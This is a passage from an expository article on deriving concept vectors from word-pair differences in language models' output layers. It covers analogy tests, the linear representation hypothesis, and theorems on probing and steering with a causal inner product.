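# Concept vectors from word pairs in the output layer of language models

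## How a language model turns vectors into words

A concept vector is a direction in a language model's vector space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as gender, verb tense or the language of a text. Of the several ways to find one, the output-layer method needs unusually little computation because it uses only vectors that the model already stores, one for each word it can produce. A researcher subtracts the vector of *king* from that of *queen*, the vector of *man* from that of *woman*, and so on for a list of pairs, then averages the differences. If the average captures gender, researchers should be able to use it to read from the model's internal state whether a female word is coming, and to make a female word more likely by changing that state. Whether it works for either purpose, and whether it works better than an arbitrary vector, depends on how the model turns vectors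 into words.

### From text to probabilities

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), it might give *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, and *of* almost none. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, but German words are split more often. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens. *King* and *king* are different tokens with different vectors. A word split into several tokens has no single vector, so *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), which gave the word-pair method its theory, used only words that are single tokens in its test model. That model was Meta's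 LLaMA-2, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens.

Given the text "Long live the", the model looks up a stored vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector at every position, mixing in information from earlier tokens. Each of these new vectors is called a hidden state. The model chooses the next token using only the last layer's hidden state at the final position, which Park and colleagues call the "context embedding".

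To get from there to a word, the model uses its unembedding matrix, a table with one vector per token, each as long as the hidden state. It takes the dot product of the hidden state with every one of these unembedding vectors: multiply the first coordinates together, then the second, and so on, and add up the products. The result is the token's logit, a score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. With *h* for the final hidden state and *u*(*y*) for the unembedding vector of token *y*,

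P(*y*) = exp(*h* · *u*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*h* · *u*(*y′*)),

where the sum runs over every token *y′* in the vocabulary.

Vectors in real models have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the final hidden state for "Long live the" is *h* = (2, −0.5).

| Token | Unembedding vector | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
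| king | (1, −1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.715 |
| queen | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.263 |
| bicycle | (−0.5, 0) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.022 |

LLaMA-2 behaves much like this. Park and colleagues found that its most probable continuation was *king*, followed by *King*, *Queen* and *queen*.

### Why the differences matter

The denominator of the softmax is the same for every token, so it drops out when one compares two of them. The log-odds of *queen* against *king*, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, is

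log [P(queen) / P(king)] = *h* · *u*(queen) − *h* · *u*(king) = *h* · (*u*(queen) − *u*(king)).

In the example, the difference between the two unembedding vectors is (0, 2). Its dot product with *h* is −1, and *e* to the power −1 is 0.37, which is the ratio of 0.263 to 0.715. The vector for *bicycle* does not affect this ratio.

A related reason to work with differences is that adding the same vector to every unembedding vector shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore depend only on how the unembedding vectors differ from one another.

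All of this follows from algebra and holds for any two words, whether *queen* and *king* or *bicycle* and *king*, in any model with a softmax output. Whether *u*(woman) − *u*(man) points the same way as *u*(queen) − *u*(king) has to be tested by experiment. If it does, one vector controls both choices and may also control the choice between *actor* and *actress*. If every pair has its own direction, the average of the differences is of little use.

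### Directions, angles and spread

A vector's direction is the way it points, regardless of its length. The vectors (0, 2) and (0, 5) have the same direction, and (0, −2) has the opposite direction. Similarly, the vector from male to female has the opposite direction to the vector from female to male.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. For (0, 2) and (1, 2) it is 0.89. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unlike in two, a pair of random vectors is almost always close to perpendicular. A cosine near 0 between two concepts is therefore weak evidence of anything, but a cosine of 0.3 between two word-pair differences may be far higher than chance would produce.

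That comparison may mislead because it assumes vectors are spread evenly in all directions, and a model's unembedding vectors may not be. Their covariance matrix describes their actual spread. It records how much each coordinate varies from token to token and which coordinates tend to rise and fall together, and one can use it to compute the variance along any direction. If the vocabulary is stretched out along one direction, two unrelated differences between vectors can look similar because both have a large component along it. Park and colleagues estimate this matrix over the vocabulary, counting every token once however rare it is in text, and use it to correct their measure of angles.

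### Input vectors, hidden states and output vectors

In this literature, "embedding" can mean several kinds of vector. An input embedding is the vector that the model looks up when it reads a token, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. A hidden state belongs to a position in a particular text, so the hidden state at *the* in "Long live the" differs from the one at *the* in "Pass me the". An unembedding vector is fixed for each token, like an input embedding, but the model uses it to produce output.

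Some models use the same matrix for input and output, a practice called weight tying. Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 tie their matrices, while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 use two separate matrices, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). Tying saves a larger share of parameters in small models. The two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a very small research model, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters.

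That last figure comes from Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. Their main result matters for word pairs because, when one matrix serves as both input and output, it is unclear which role a difference such as *queen* minus *king* reflects. They compared two training runs of the model OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. After fitting the best linear map from one matrix to the other, they found a mean cosine of 0.72 between the tied vectors and the untied output vectors, against 0.53 for the untied input vectors. They attribute this to the output side sending much larger corrections to the shared matrix than the input side does early in training. The two runs used different versions of the training data, which may have affected the comparison, but a second pair of models gave the same ordering (0.64 against 0.51). A word-pair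 vector from a tied model is therefore probably more an output vector than an input one. In an untied model, the choice of matrix matters a good deal, since the untied OLMo's input and output vectors had a mean cosine of only 0.57 even after fitting.

Hidden states of inner layers have the same length as the final one, so a researcher can multiply them by the unembedding matrix too. This is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 to see what a model would predict if it stopped early. It assumes that inner layers use the same coordinates as the last layer, and Lopardo and colleagues note that they often do not. The log-odds formula above is exact only for the final hidden state. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) make this point in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* when they criticize work that uses final-layer theory to justify claims about the rest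 of the network. They also point out that experiments tend to find concepts easiest to read and change in the middle layers, where the theory does not apply, and that nobody has explained this mismatch.

### Three meanings of "linear"

When researchers claim that a model represents a concept linearly, they can mean quite different things. Park and colleagues separate three.

In the subspace sense, a model represents gender linearly if the differences between word pairs, such as *queen* minus *king* and *woman* minus *man*, are all parallel, whatever their lengths. The idea goes back to well-known analogies in earlier word vectors, such as those from word2vec.

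In the measurement sense, a model represents a concept linearly if a linear probe can read it from the hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Normally a researcher fits the weights and the threshold to labelled examples, such as a few thousand French and Spanish passages. A word-pair vector can supply the weights without fitting. In the toy example, the dot product of *h* with (0, 2) is negative, so the model is more likely to output *king*. If the French texts in a sample were mostly about men, a fitted probe for French could pick up on maleness, while a vector built from pairs of translated words would not. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that the word-pair vector might be "an ideal probing representation", although this requires the words in each pair to differ only in the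 concept.

In the intervention sense, a model represents a concept linearly if adding some vector, called a steering vector, to the hidden state changes that concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone. Adding (0, 1) to *h* in the toy example gives (2, 0.5), which swaps the probabilities of *king* and *queen* and leaves *bicycle* at 0.022. Park and colleagues did the equivalent in LLaMA-2 with a vector they derived from word pairs. At the highest strength they used, *queen* ranked first and *king* was no longer in the top five. The toy example makes steering look easier than it is, because *bicycle* has a zero in the coordinate that the steering vector changes. With tens of thousands of tokens, the probabilities of some unrelated ones will usually change too. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists other problems: directions can drift from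 one layer or language to another, and concepts are rarely perfectly orthogonal.

Park and colleagues proved that the three senses coincide under certain conditions, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose a model stores a feature by adding some multiple of (1, 10) to its hidden state, and nothing else affects the first coordinate. A probe with direction (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate and recovers the feature's strength exactly, yet the cosine between the two directions is 0.10. Steering with the probe's direction would therefore push the hidden state in the wrong direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves more generally that the direction that represents a feature and the direction used to read it can be almost perpendicular, unless both vectors have lengths near 1.

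Lee and colleagues stress that a probe can find information in a hidden state that the rest of the network does not use. Only an intervention can show that the output depends on that information.

### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Elhage, Hume and colleagues popularized the general claim behind all this, the linear representation hypothesis, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They define it to mean that each feature of the input has its own direction, and that a model represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. They give examples and also argue that linear representations are to be expected because most of the computation in a neural network is linear. A later neuron can therefore pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step, whereas other formats would take several layers to decode. They add that a model can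 hold more features than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, although the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase and counted two new papers using it in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Three earlier papers had used it for other ideas, the first in 1976 about people picturing quantities along a number line. A large share of the recent papers assume the hypothesis to justify probes or steering vectors and do not test it.

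Their exact assumptions are often vague. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't rule out other kinds. In a later review of the post, Smith wished it had argued more boldly against the "strong feature hypothesis", which adds to the strong form the assumption that each direction has one meaning that people can understand. Smith also conceded that the evidence for the weak form is only that one can often find clear examples.

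The best-known counterexample to the strong form is a circle. Engels and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models*, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they add and scale as vectors do. Olah cared mainly about the second, which a circle can satisfy. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that circles can emerge when a network compresses one-dimensional features, though it also describes features that seem not to scale as vectors do. The dispute matters less for word pairs, because a concept with two values, such as male and female, needs only one direction.

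The weak form has the opposite problem, because hardly anything could refute it. If someone finds a feature that is not a direction, a defender can answer that it was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose dropping the general question and making claims that specify the model, the layer, the feature and the set of texts, and whether a linear function can read the feature or the model uses it. "In LLaMA-2, adding this vector to the final hidden state raises *queen* over *king* on these fifty prompts" meets that standard and could turn out to be false, whereas "Language models represent gender linearly" does not meet it.

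## Analogy tests on word vectors

Researchers first used static word vectors to test whether word pairs share a direction. Like unembedding vectors, static word vectors stay the same in every context. Methods for learning them use the words that appear near each word in text, so words with similar surroundings end up with similar vectors.

### The original test

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig proposed a test with questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" To answer "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", one computes *b* − *a* + *c* from the word vectors and takes the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Researchers call the difference *b* − *a* the offset of the pair. If every male–female pair had the same offset, adding it to the vector for *king* would give exactly the vector for *queen*.

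The vectors came from a recurrent neural network, an early kind of neural language model, trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. With the largest vectors, accuracy on grammatical questions was 39.6% overall, with 62.2% for verbs, 29.2% for nouns and 23.9% for adjectives. Random guesses from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would almost never be right. Vectors of 640 dimensions from latent semantic analysis, an older method, scored 11.3%, compared with 34.7% for the network's vectors of the same size.

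Scores on analogy tests soon rose. Mikolov and other researchers at Google released word2vec, a fast method for learning word vectors, together with a test of 19,544 questions on 14 relations, now known as the Google test. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced a rival method of the same name, which scored about 75% on the Google test. That was the top of the range of scores given in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017).

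### A harder set of relations

An average accuracy of 75% can hide large differences between relations. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, cited an earlier experiment in which accuracy on single relations of the Google test ranged from 11% to 99%. Two of the test's five semantic relations are the same one, between capitals and countries, and together they supply 57% of the semantic questions.

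Gladkova and colleagues therefore built the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into almost 100,000 questions. The relations are divided equally among four types: inflection (forms of the same word), derivation (new words made with prefixes and suffixes), lexical relations such as synonymy, and encyclopedic relations (facts about the world), which include male–female pairs such as *actor* and *actress*. For the grammatical relations, the compilers left out words that can be more than one part of speech, such as *walks*. Where a question has several good answers, such as *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*, they accept any of them.

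They then trained GloVe on five billion words and gave the same vectors both tests. The score was 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. Since the vectors had not changed, the fall must come from the questions. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, broke down the BATS scores of similar GloVe vectors, and of word2vec vectors from the same text:

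| Type of relation | Examples | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student : students, strong : stronger | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Encyclopedic | Athens : Greece, actor : actress | 31.5% | 26.5% |
| Lexical | sofa : couch, car : engine | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Derivation | life : lifeless, create : recreate | 10.2% | 11.2% |

The two types on which both sets of vectors score about 10% make up half of BATS but almost none of the Google test.

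Scores vary even more between single relations. Gladkova and colleagues published scores for each relation, using vectors they made by compressing a table of word co-occurrence counts. Their best model of this kind scored 77% on capitals, 71% on regular plurals and 61% on comparatives, but only 25% on male–female pairs. It scored 16% on exact synonyms, 3% on parts and wholes such as *car* and *engine*, and 0% on members and groups such as *player* and *team*.

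Gladkova and colleagues could not explain why lexical relations are so hard. Synonyms may be hard partly because synonymy is symmetric and so has no natural direction. If *sofa* is a synonym of *couch*, then *couch* is a synonym of *sofa*, and the offset in one direction is the negative of the offset in the other. Drozd and colleagues add that the synonyms in BATS mix nouns, verbs and adjectives, so the answers do not form one class of words. Lee and colleagues take GloVe's drop in performance as evidence that linear structure depends on the vectors, the test set and the relation.

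### Excluding the words in the question

Good scores depend on excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers, because the word nearest to *b* − *a* + *c* is usually *c* itself. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, argued that under this rule a set of vectors can pass the test even if the word pairs share no offset.

Suppose the question is "debug is to debugging as scream is to what?" and the vectors have two coordinates. In this invented example, the offset from *debug* to *debugging* is (0, 1), and adding it to the vector for *scream*, (6, 2), gives (6, 3).

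| Word | Vector | Cosine with (6, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| scream | (6, 2) | 0.990 |
| screaming | (7, 2) | 0.983 |
| debug | (2, 5) | 0.747 |
| debugging | (2, 6) | 0.707 |
| banana | (−3, 4) | −0.179 |

The nearest word is *scream*. Once the rule removes it, *screaming* is the nearest remaining word, and the answer counts as correct. Yet the offset from *scream* to *screaming* is (1, 0), at right angles to the offset from *debug* to *debugging*. *Screaming* is chosen only because it is close to *scream*. Subtracting the *debug*-to-*debugging* offset instead of adding it would give the same answer.

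Linzen found the same thing in real word2vec vectors. With no words excluded, the nearest word was *c* in 93% of questions on the Google test and *b* in another 5%. To see how much the offset contributed, Linzen tested rules that ignore or reverse it. On plurals, the nearest neighbour of *c* was the right answer 70% of the time, and reversing the offset gave the right answer 45% of the time. Overall, the standard method scored 60%, the nearest neighbour of *c* scored 24%, and the word nearest to *b* and *c* together scored 31%. About half of the standard method's success therefore depended on the offset, and the simpler rules did badly on superlatives such as *worst*.

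Linzen also reversed the questions. The offset from *Illinois* to *Chicago* is the offset from *Chicago* to *Illinois* with the opposite sign, so a test of offsets should give similar scores in both directions. Reversing the questions lowered accuracy on American cities and states from 69% to 17%, perhaps because many cities share a state. But accuracy on capitals and countries also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country in the list has one capital.

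Linzen grants that a person solving such puzzles would also rule out the words in the question. Doing so is sensible in a puzzle, but it makes the score poor evidence of how the vectors are arranged in space.

On BATS, Rogers and colleagues likewise found that *c* was the most common answer when they did not exclude it. Accuracy was lower when the correct answer was farther from *c*, which would help explain why derivation is hard, since *happiness* and *happy* occur in different contexts, whereas *man* and *woman* go with many of the same verbs. They also noticed that the exclusion sometimes rules out the correct answer, as in "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the answer is *white*.

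Rogers and colleagues suspected that *c* wins because offsets are too short to move the result far. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured them and found them about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is their direction. Write *o* for the offset in the question, *b* − *a*, and *o′* for the true one, *d* − *c*, where *d* is the correct answer. If all word vectors have length 1, *d* beats *c* only if

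(*c* + *o*) · (*d* − *c*) > 0, which is the same as *o* · *o′* > 1 − *c* · *d*.

The squared length of *o′* is 2(1 − *c* · *d*), so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that the cosine between them exceeds 0.5. Few relations come near that. In word2vec, the average cosine between offsets was 0.295 for inflection, the highest of the four relation types. Allowing the input words as answers cut word2vec's accuracy on inflection from 68.6% to 9.9%, and GloVe's from 64.5% to 22.4%.

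A cosine of 0.3 between offsets is too low to pass the test unless the question's own words are excluded as answers, but it is well above what chance would produce in 300 dimensions. Critics often left unclear whether they rejected the test or the idea that word pairs share an offset. Fournier and colleagues argue for rejecting only the test.

### Averaging over many pairs

The standard test takes its offset from a single pair of words, and the words in any pair differ in more than one way. *Queen* is also the name of a band, as Drozd and colleagues point out, so its vector reflects many texts unrelated to monarchs. To address this, they held out two of the 50 pairs for each relation in BATS, averaged the offsets of the other 48, and added the average to the vector of the first word in each held-out pair. Concept vectors are built from unembedding differences in the same way.

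Averaging raised GloVe's score on BATS from 28.1% to 34.4%. Most of the gain came from encyclopedic relations (31.5% to 44.8%) and inflection (59.9% to 68.8%), while lexical relations and derivation gained only one or two points. On the Google test, averaging raised word2vec's score from 75.1% to 80.3% but left GloVe's overall score at about 79%. In a separate test of Russian noun cases, adding pairs beyond about 50 brought little further benefit. Averaging thus helps most where single pairs already work fairly well. This is expected if averaging removes noise around a direction the pairs share, since it cannot create a direction they lack.

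The mean offset across word pairs equals the difference between the mean vector of the second words and the mean vector of the first words. Shuffling the second words, so that *king* is matched with *actress* and *man* with *queen*, therefore doesn't change the mean offset. A mean offset that works well shows that the two groups of words lie apart in a consistent direction, but not that each pair follows that direction.

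Drozd and colleagues also tried a method without offsets. They trained a classifier to recognize the class of the answers, such as capitals, and multiplied its probability for each word by the word's similarity to *c*. With word2vec, accuracy on derivation rose from 11.2% to 45.6%. The vectors evidently held information about these relations that adding an offset did not recover, so a low analogy score does not mean that the vectors lack the relation. Any method that uses one vector per word would still make some errors. For example, given "crow is to murder as fish is to what?", where the answer is *school*, the standard method returned *killing*.

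### Measuring whether offsets are parallel

A more direct approach is to compare the offsets with one another instead of searching for a nearest word. Fournier and colleagues computed the cosine between every two offsets in a relation and took the mean. They warn that the mean can also be misleading, because if countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital will point roughly the same way, even for a wrong pair such as *France* and *Beijing*.

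They therefore compared the true pairs with shuffled ones. For each relation they reassigned the second words at random 50 times, computed the cosines again, and measured how well the size of a cosine separates true pairs from shuffled ones. The resulting pairing score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine between true offsets is higher than one between shuffled offsets. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For word2vec they found:

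| Type of relation | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Offsets between words drawn entirely at random had a mean cosine of 0.000, so the shuffled pairs are far from random. The effect of word class is clearest in the encyclopedic relations, whose offsets are more parallel than those of derivation. Shuffling the pairs hardly changes how parallel these offsets are, so most of the agreement comes from where the two classes of words lie. The mean cosine was higher still, at 0.260, when Fournier and colleagues paired the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another.

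A further trap concerns averages. Each offset contributes to the mean, so it will agree with the mean to some extent whatever it is. Fournier and colleagues show that if *N* offsets of length 1 have a mean cosine of *m* with one another, their average cosine with their own mean direction is

√(1/*N* + *m*(*N* − 1)/*N*).

For 50 mutually perpendicular offsets, which have nothing in common, this gives 0.14. It gives 0.56 for *m* = 0.295 and 0.36 for the shuffled pairs, where *m* = 0.111. A figure such as 0.56 is therefore easy to overrate unless a researcher compares it with the figure for shuffled pairs or leaves each pair out of the average before testing it.

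Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, summarize these results as showing that the offsets in a relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than expected by chance. Researchers disagree about why word statistics produce even this much parallelism, and the paper rejects one proposed explanation.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between models. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a hand-built database of general knowledge, scored 36.0% on inflection in the standard test, compared with 68.6% for word2vec. But its pairing score was 0.924, the highest of the six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues compared in 2020. The six also included the token vectors of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which uses the same matrix for input and output. They scored 0.732 on derivation, 0.651 on inflection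 and 0.513, almost chance, on encyclopedic relations. All six sets scored clearly above chance on inflection, but none scored above 0.552 on lexical relations. Researchers have since tried many of the same pairs on the output vectors of much larger models.

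## What theory predicts from parallel word pairs

Analogy tests measure how nearly parallel the word pairs of a relation are. Park and colleagues worked out what would follow in the output layer of language models if the pairs were exactly parallel. Assuming that all pairs for a concept share a direction, they derived how to read the concept from the final hidden state, how to change it, and which way of measuring angles connects these two operations.

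### Concepts and word pairs

Park and colleagues define a concept as an unobserved variable that the text so far influences and that in turn influences the next word. Its two values have a fixed order, such as male and then female, which gives the concept's vector a sign. A word pair consists of the two words the model would output if only the concept's value changed. They assume that the value can be determined from the word, so *king* always counts as male.

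Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language are separable because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both at once. Concepts can be separable even if some combinations are rare, as long as all of them are possible.

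A concept *W* has what Park and colleagues call an unembedding representation if there is a vector *v*(*W*) such that, for every pair (*y*₀, *y*₁),

*u*(*y*₁) − *u*(*y*₀) = α *v*(*W*),

where α is a positive number that may differ from pair to pair. The mean difference over many pairs is an estimate of this *v*(*W*). Its length is arbitrary, but its sign is not.

Four tokens with two coordinates each can illustrate the theory. Suppose *king* is (0, 0), *queen* is (1, 0), *King* is (1, 1) and *Queen* is (2, 1). The difference from male to female is (1, 0) for both the lowercase and capitalized pairs, and the difference from lowercase to capitalized is (1, 1) for both the male and female pairs. Both concepts therefore meet the definition exactly. The ordinary cosine between their vectors is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees.

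### Reading a concept from the hidden state

The measurement theorem takes two steps. For any pair of the concept *W*,

log [P(*y*₁) / P(*y*₀)] = *h* · (*u*(*y*₁) − *u*(*y*₀)) = α *h* · *v*(*W*).

The first step holds for any two words, because the softmax denominators cancel. The second substitutes the definition of *v*(*W*). If the next word is one of the two words in a pair, *h* · *v*(*W*) and the pair's own factor α determine the odds between them. The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption that the pairs are parallel, so the argument depends mainly on whether that assumption holds.

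Assuming that differences are parallel places a strong constraint on a model's probabilities. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that two differences are parallel, in the part of the space that affects the output, exactly when the log-odds of one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of the other after every possible text. In commentary on a chess game, the odds of *queen* against *king* depend on which piece is about to move, but the odds of *woman* against *man* do not. A model that predicts chess commentary well therefore cannot have exactly parallel differences for these two pairs.

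Word frequency poses a similar problem. Because every α is positive, exact parallelism would mean that, after any given text, the model assigns a higher probability either to the female word in every pair or to the male word in every pair. For example, it could not make *king* more likely than *queen* and *waitress* more likely than *waiter* after the same text.

Park and colleagues expect the pairs in real models to be only approximately parallel, and their theorem does not bound the resulting error. If a pair's difference is α *v*(*W*) + *e*, its log-odds gain an extra term *h* · *e*, which can be larger than the main term. For example, the inflection offsets of word2vec have an average cosine of about 0.56 with their mean direction, so roughly 69% of a typical offset's squared length lies outside that direction. Experiments are needed to determine whether a concept vector still works as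 a probe in such a case.

### Changing a concept

For steering, Park and colleagues start from pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let *h*₀ and *h*₁ be the final hidden states for the two texts. A suitable pair of texts meets two conditions:

- The female value is more probable under *h*₁ than under *h*₀.
- For each gender, the probabilities of any causally separable concept, such as capitalization, are the same under *h*₀ and *h*₁.

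Park and colleagues call a vector the embedding representation of the concept if *h*₁ − *h*₀ is a positive multiple of that vector for all suitable pairs of texts. The embedding representation serves as the steering vector, written *s*(*W*) below.

The measurement theorem turns both conditions into statements about dot products. Moving from *h*₀ to *h*₁ raises the odds of the female word only if (*h*₁ − *h*₀) · *v*(gender) is positive. It leaves the odds of the capitalized word alone only if (*h*₁ − *h*₀) · *v*(capitalization) is zero. In general,

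*s*(*W*) · *v*(*W*) > 0 and *s*(*W*) · *v*(*Z*) = 0

for every concept *Z* that is causally separable with *W*.

The intervention theorem follows by substitution. After one adds *c* times *s*(*W*) to the hidden state, the log-odds of a pair for *Z* are α(*h* + *c* *s*(*W*)) · *v*(*Z*), which equals α *h* · *v*(*Z*), their original value. The log-odds of a pair for *W* grow in proportion to *c*.

In the four-token example, the steering vector for gender must be perpendicular to (1, 1) and have a positive dot product with (1, 0), so it points along (1, −1). The table compares it with the concept vector (1, 0), starting from the hidden state (−1, 0.5).

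| Token | Unembedding vector | Initial probability | After adding (2, −2) | After adding (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0.455 | 0.167 | 0.049 |
| queen | (1, 0) | 0.167 | 0.455 | 0.133 |
| King | (1, 1) | 0.276 | 0.102 | 0.220 |
| Queen | (2, 1) | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.598 |

Adding either (2, −2) or (2, 0) raises the log-odds of *queen* against *king* by 2. Adding (2, −2) swaps the male and female probabilities and leaves *King* 0.61 times as likely as *king*. Adding (2, 0) makes *King* 4.5 times as likely as *king*, and the capitalized *Queen* becomes the most likely word.

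The gender pairs alone determine the concept vector *v*(gender), but the steering vector *s*(gender) also depends on every concept that should stay the same when gender changes.

Even with the right steering vector, the theorem covers only the odds between paired words. Suppose the vocabulary also contains *bicycle*, with the vector (0, −1). Adding (2, −2) then raises the probability of *bicycle* from 0.22 to 0.43, although the odds of *King* against *king* stay the same. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), three of whom wrote the original theory, raise this objection to it in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* and propose a method called dual steering to reduce such side effects.

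### Why training does not fix angles

In the example, the concept vector and the steering vector for gender are 45 degrees apart. That angle depends on the model's coordinate system, which the training objective does not determine.

Take any invertible matrix *A* and any vector *b*. Replace every unembedding vector *u*(*y*) with *A* *u*(*y*) + *b*, and every hidden state *h* with *A*⁻ᵀ*h*, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of *A*. The new logit of token *y* is

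(*A*⁻ᵀ*h*) · (*A* *u*(*y*) + *b*) = *h* · *u*(*y*) + (*A*⁻ᵀ*h*) · *b*.

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and doesn't change any next-token probability. Training scores a model only on these probabilities, so, as Park and colleagues point out, it doesn't favor one version of the vectors over another.

For instance, let *A* turn (*x*, *y*) into (*x* − *y*, *y*). The four tokens move to (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the hidden state (−1, 0.5) becomes (−1, −0.5). The four logits are still 0, −1, −0.5 and −1.5. But the gender vector is now (1, 0) and the capitalization vector is (0, 1), so the angle between them has increased from 45 to 90 degrees. Adding the gender vector to the hidden state changed capitalization in the original coordinates, but it no longer does. Two models with identical outputs can therefore respond differently to the same steering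 method.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear change preserves whether two differences are parallel, as well as the dimension of the space that a set of vectors spans. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve cosines and right angles. Uniform rescaling changes lengths, including the strength of a steering vector.

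Yao and colleagues also explain why probe weights cannot simply be used as a steering vector. Multiplying all hidden states by an invertible matrix *B* requires multiplying steering vectors by *B* too, but probe weights by *B*⁻ᵀ. They prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors works consistently for all invertible *B*, unless it always gives zero or uses extra structure such as an inner product. This is easy to overlook because software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length. A researcher who adds probe weights to a hidden state implicitly chooses the ordinary dot product as the inner product.

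Yao and colleagues accept that training yields one particular set of vectors, whose angles are facts about that model, but they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the angles recur across training runs. Training may also favour some coordinates for reasons other than the objective. Park and colleagues suggest this may be why ordinary angles turned out fairly sensible in LLaMA-2.

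### The causal inner product

An inner product is a rule that turns two vectors into a number and thereby defines lengths and angles. The dot product is the most familiar one. Any other can be written as *a*ᵀ*M* *b*, where *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. Park and colleagues call an inner product causal if it puts causally separable concepts at right angles:

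*v*(*W*)ᵀ *M* *v*(*Z*) = 0 whenever *W* and *Z* are causally separable.

They chose this property on the intuition that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. The property is useful for converting concept vectors into steering vectors. The vector *M* *v*(*W*) meets the two requirements for a steering vector: its dot product with *v*(*W*) is positive, because it is a squared length, and its dot product with *v*(*Z*) is zero, by the definition above. Only one direction meets these requirements if *v*(*W*) and the vectors of *d* − 1 concepts separable from *W* form a basis of the *d*-dimensional space. In that case *s*(*W*) = *M* *v*(*W*), up to a positive factor.

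Finding *M* from the definition would require vectors for a very large number of concepts, since LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 coordinates. Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from the vocabulary. They assume that when *W* and *Z* are causally separable, the scores *s*(*W*) · *u* and *s*(*Z*) · *u* are uncorrelated for a token drawn uniformly at random. Roughly, learning that a random word is French should reveal little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies only to the list of tokens, so gender and language may still be correlated in running text.

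Now take *d* concepts that are all separable from one another and whose vectors form a basis. Scale each vector to length 1 under *M*, and make them the columns of a matrix *G*. Since the columns are perpendicular under *M*,

*G*ᵀ*M* *G* = *I*, and therefore *M*⁻¹ = *G* *G*ᵀ,

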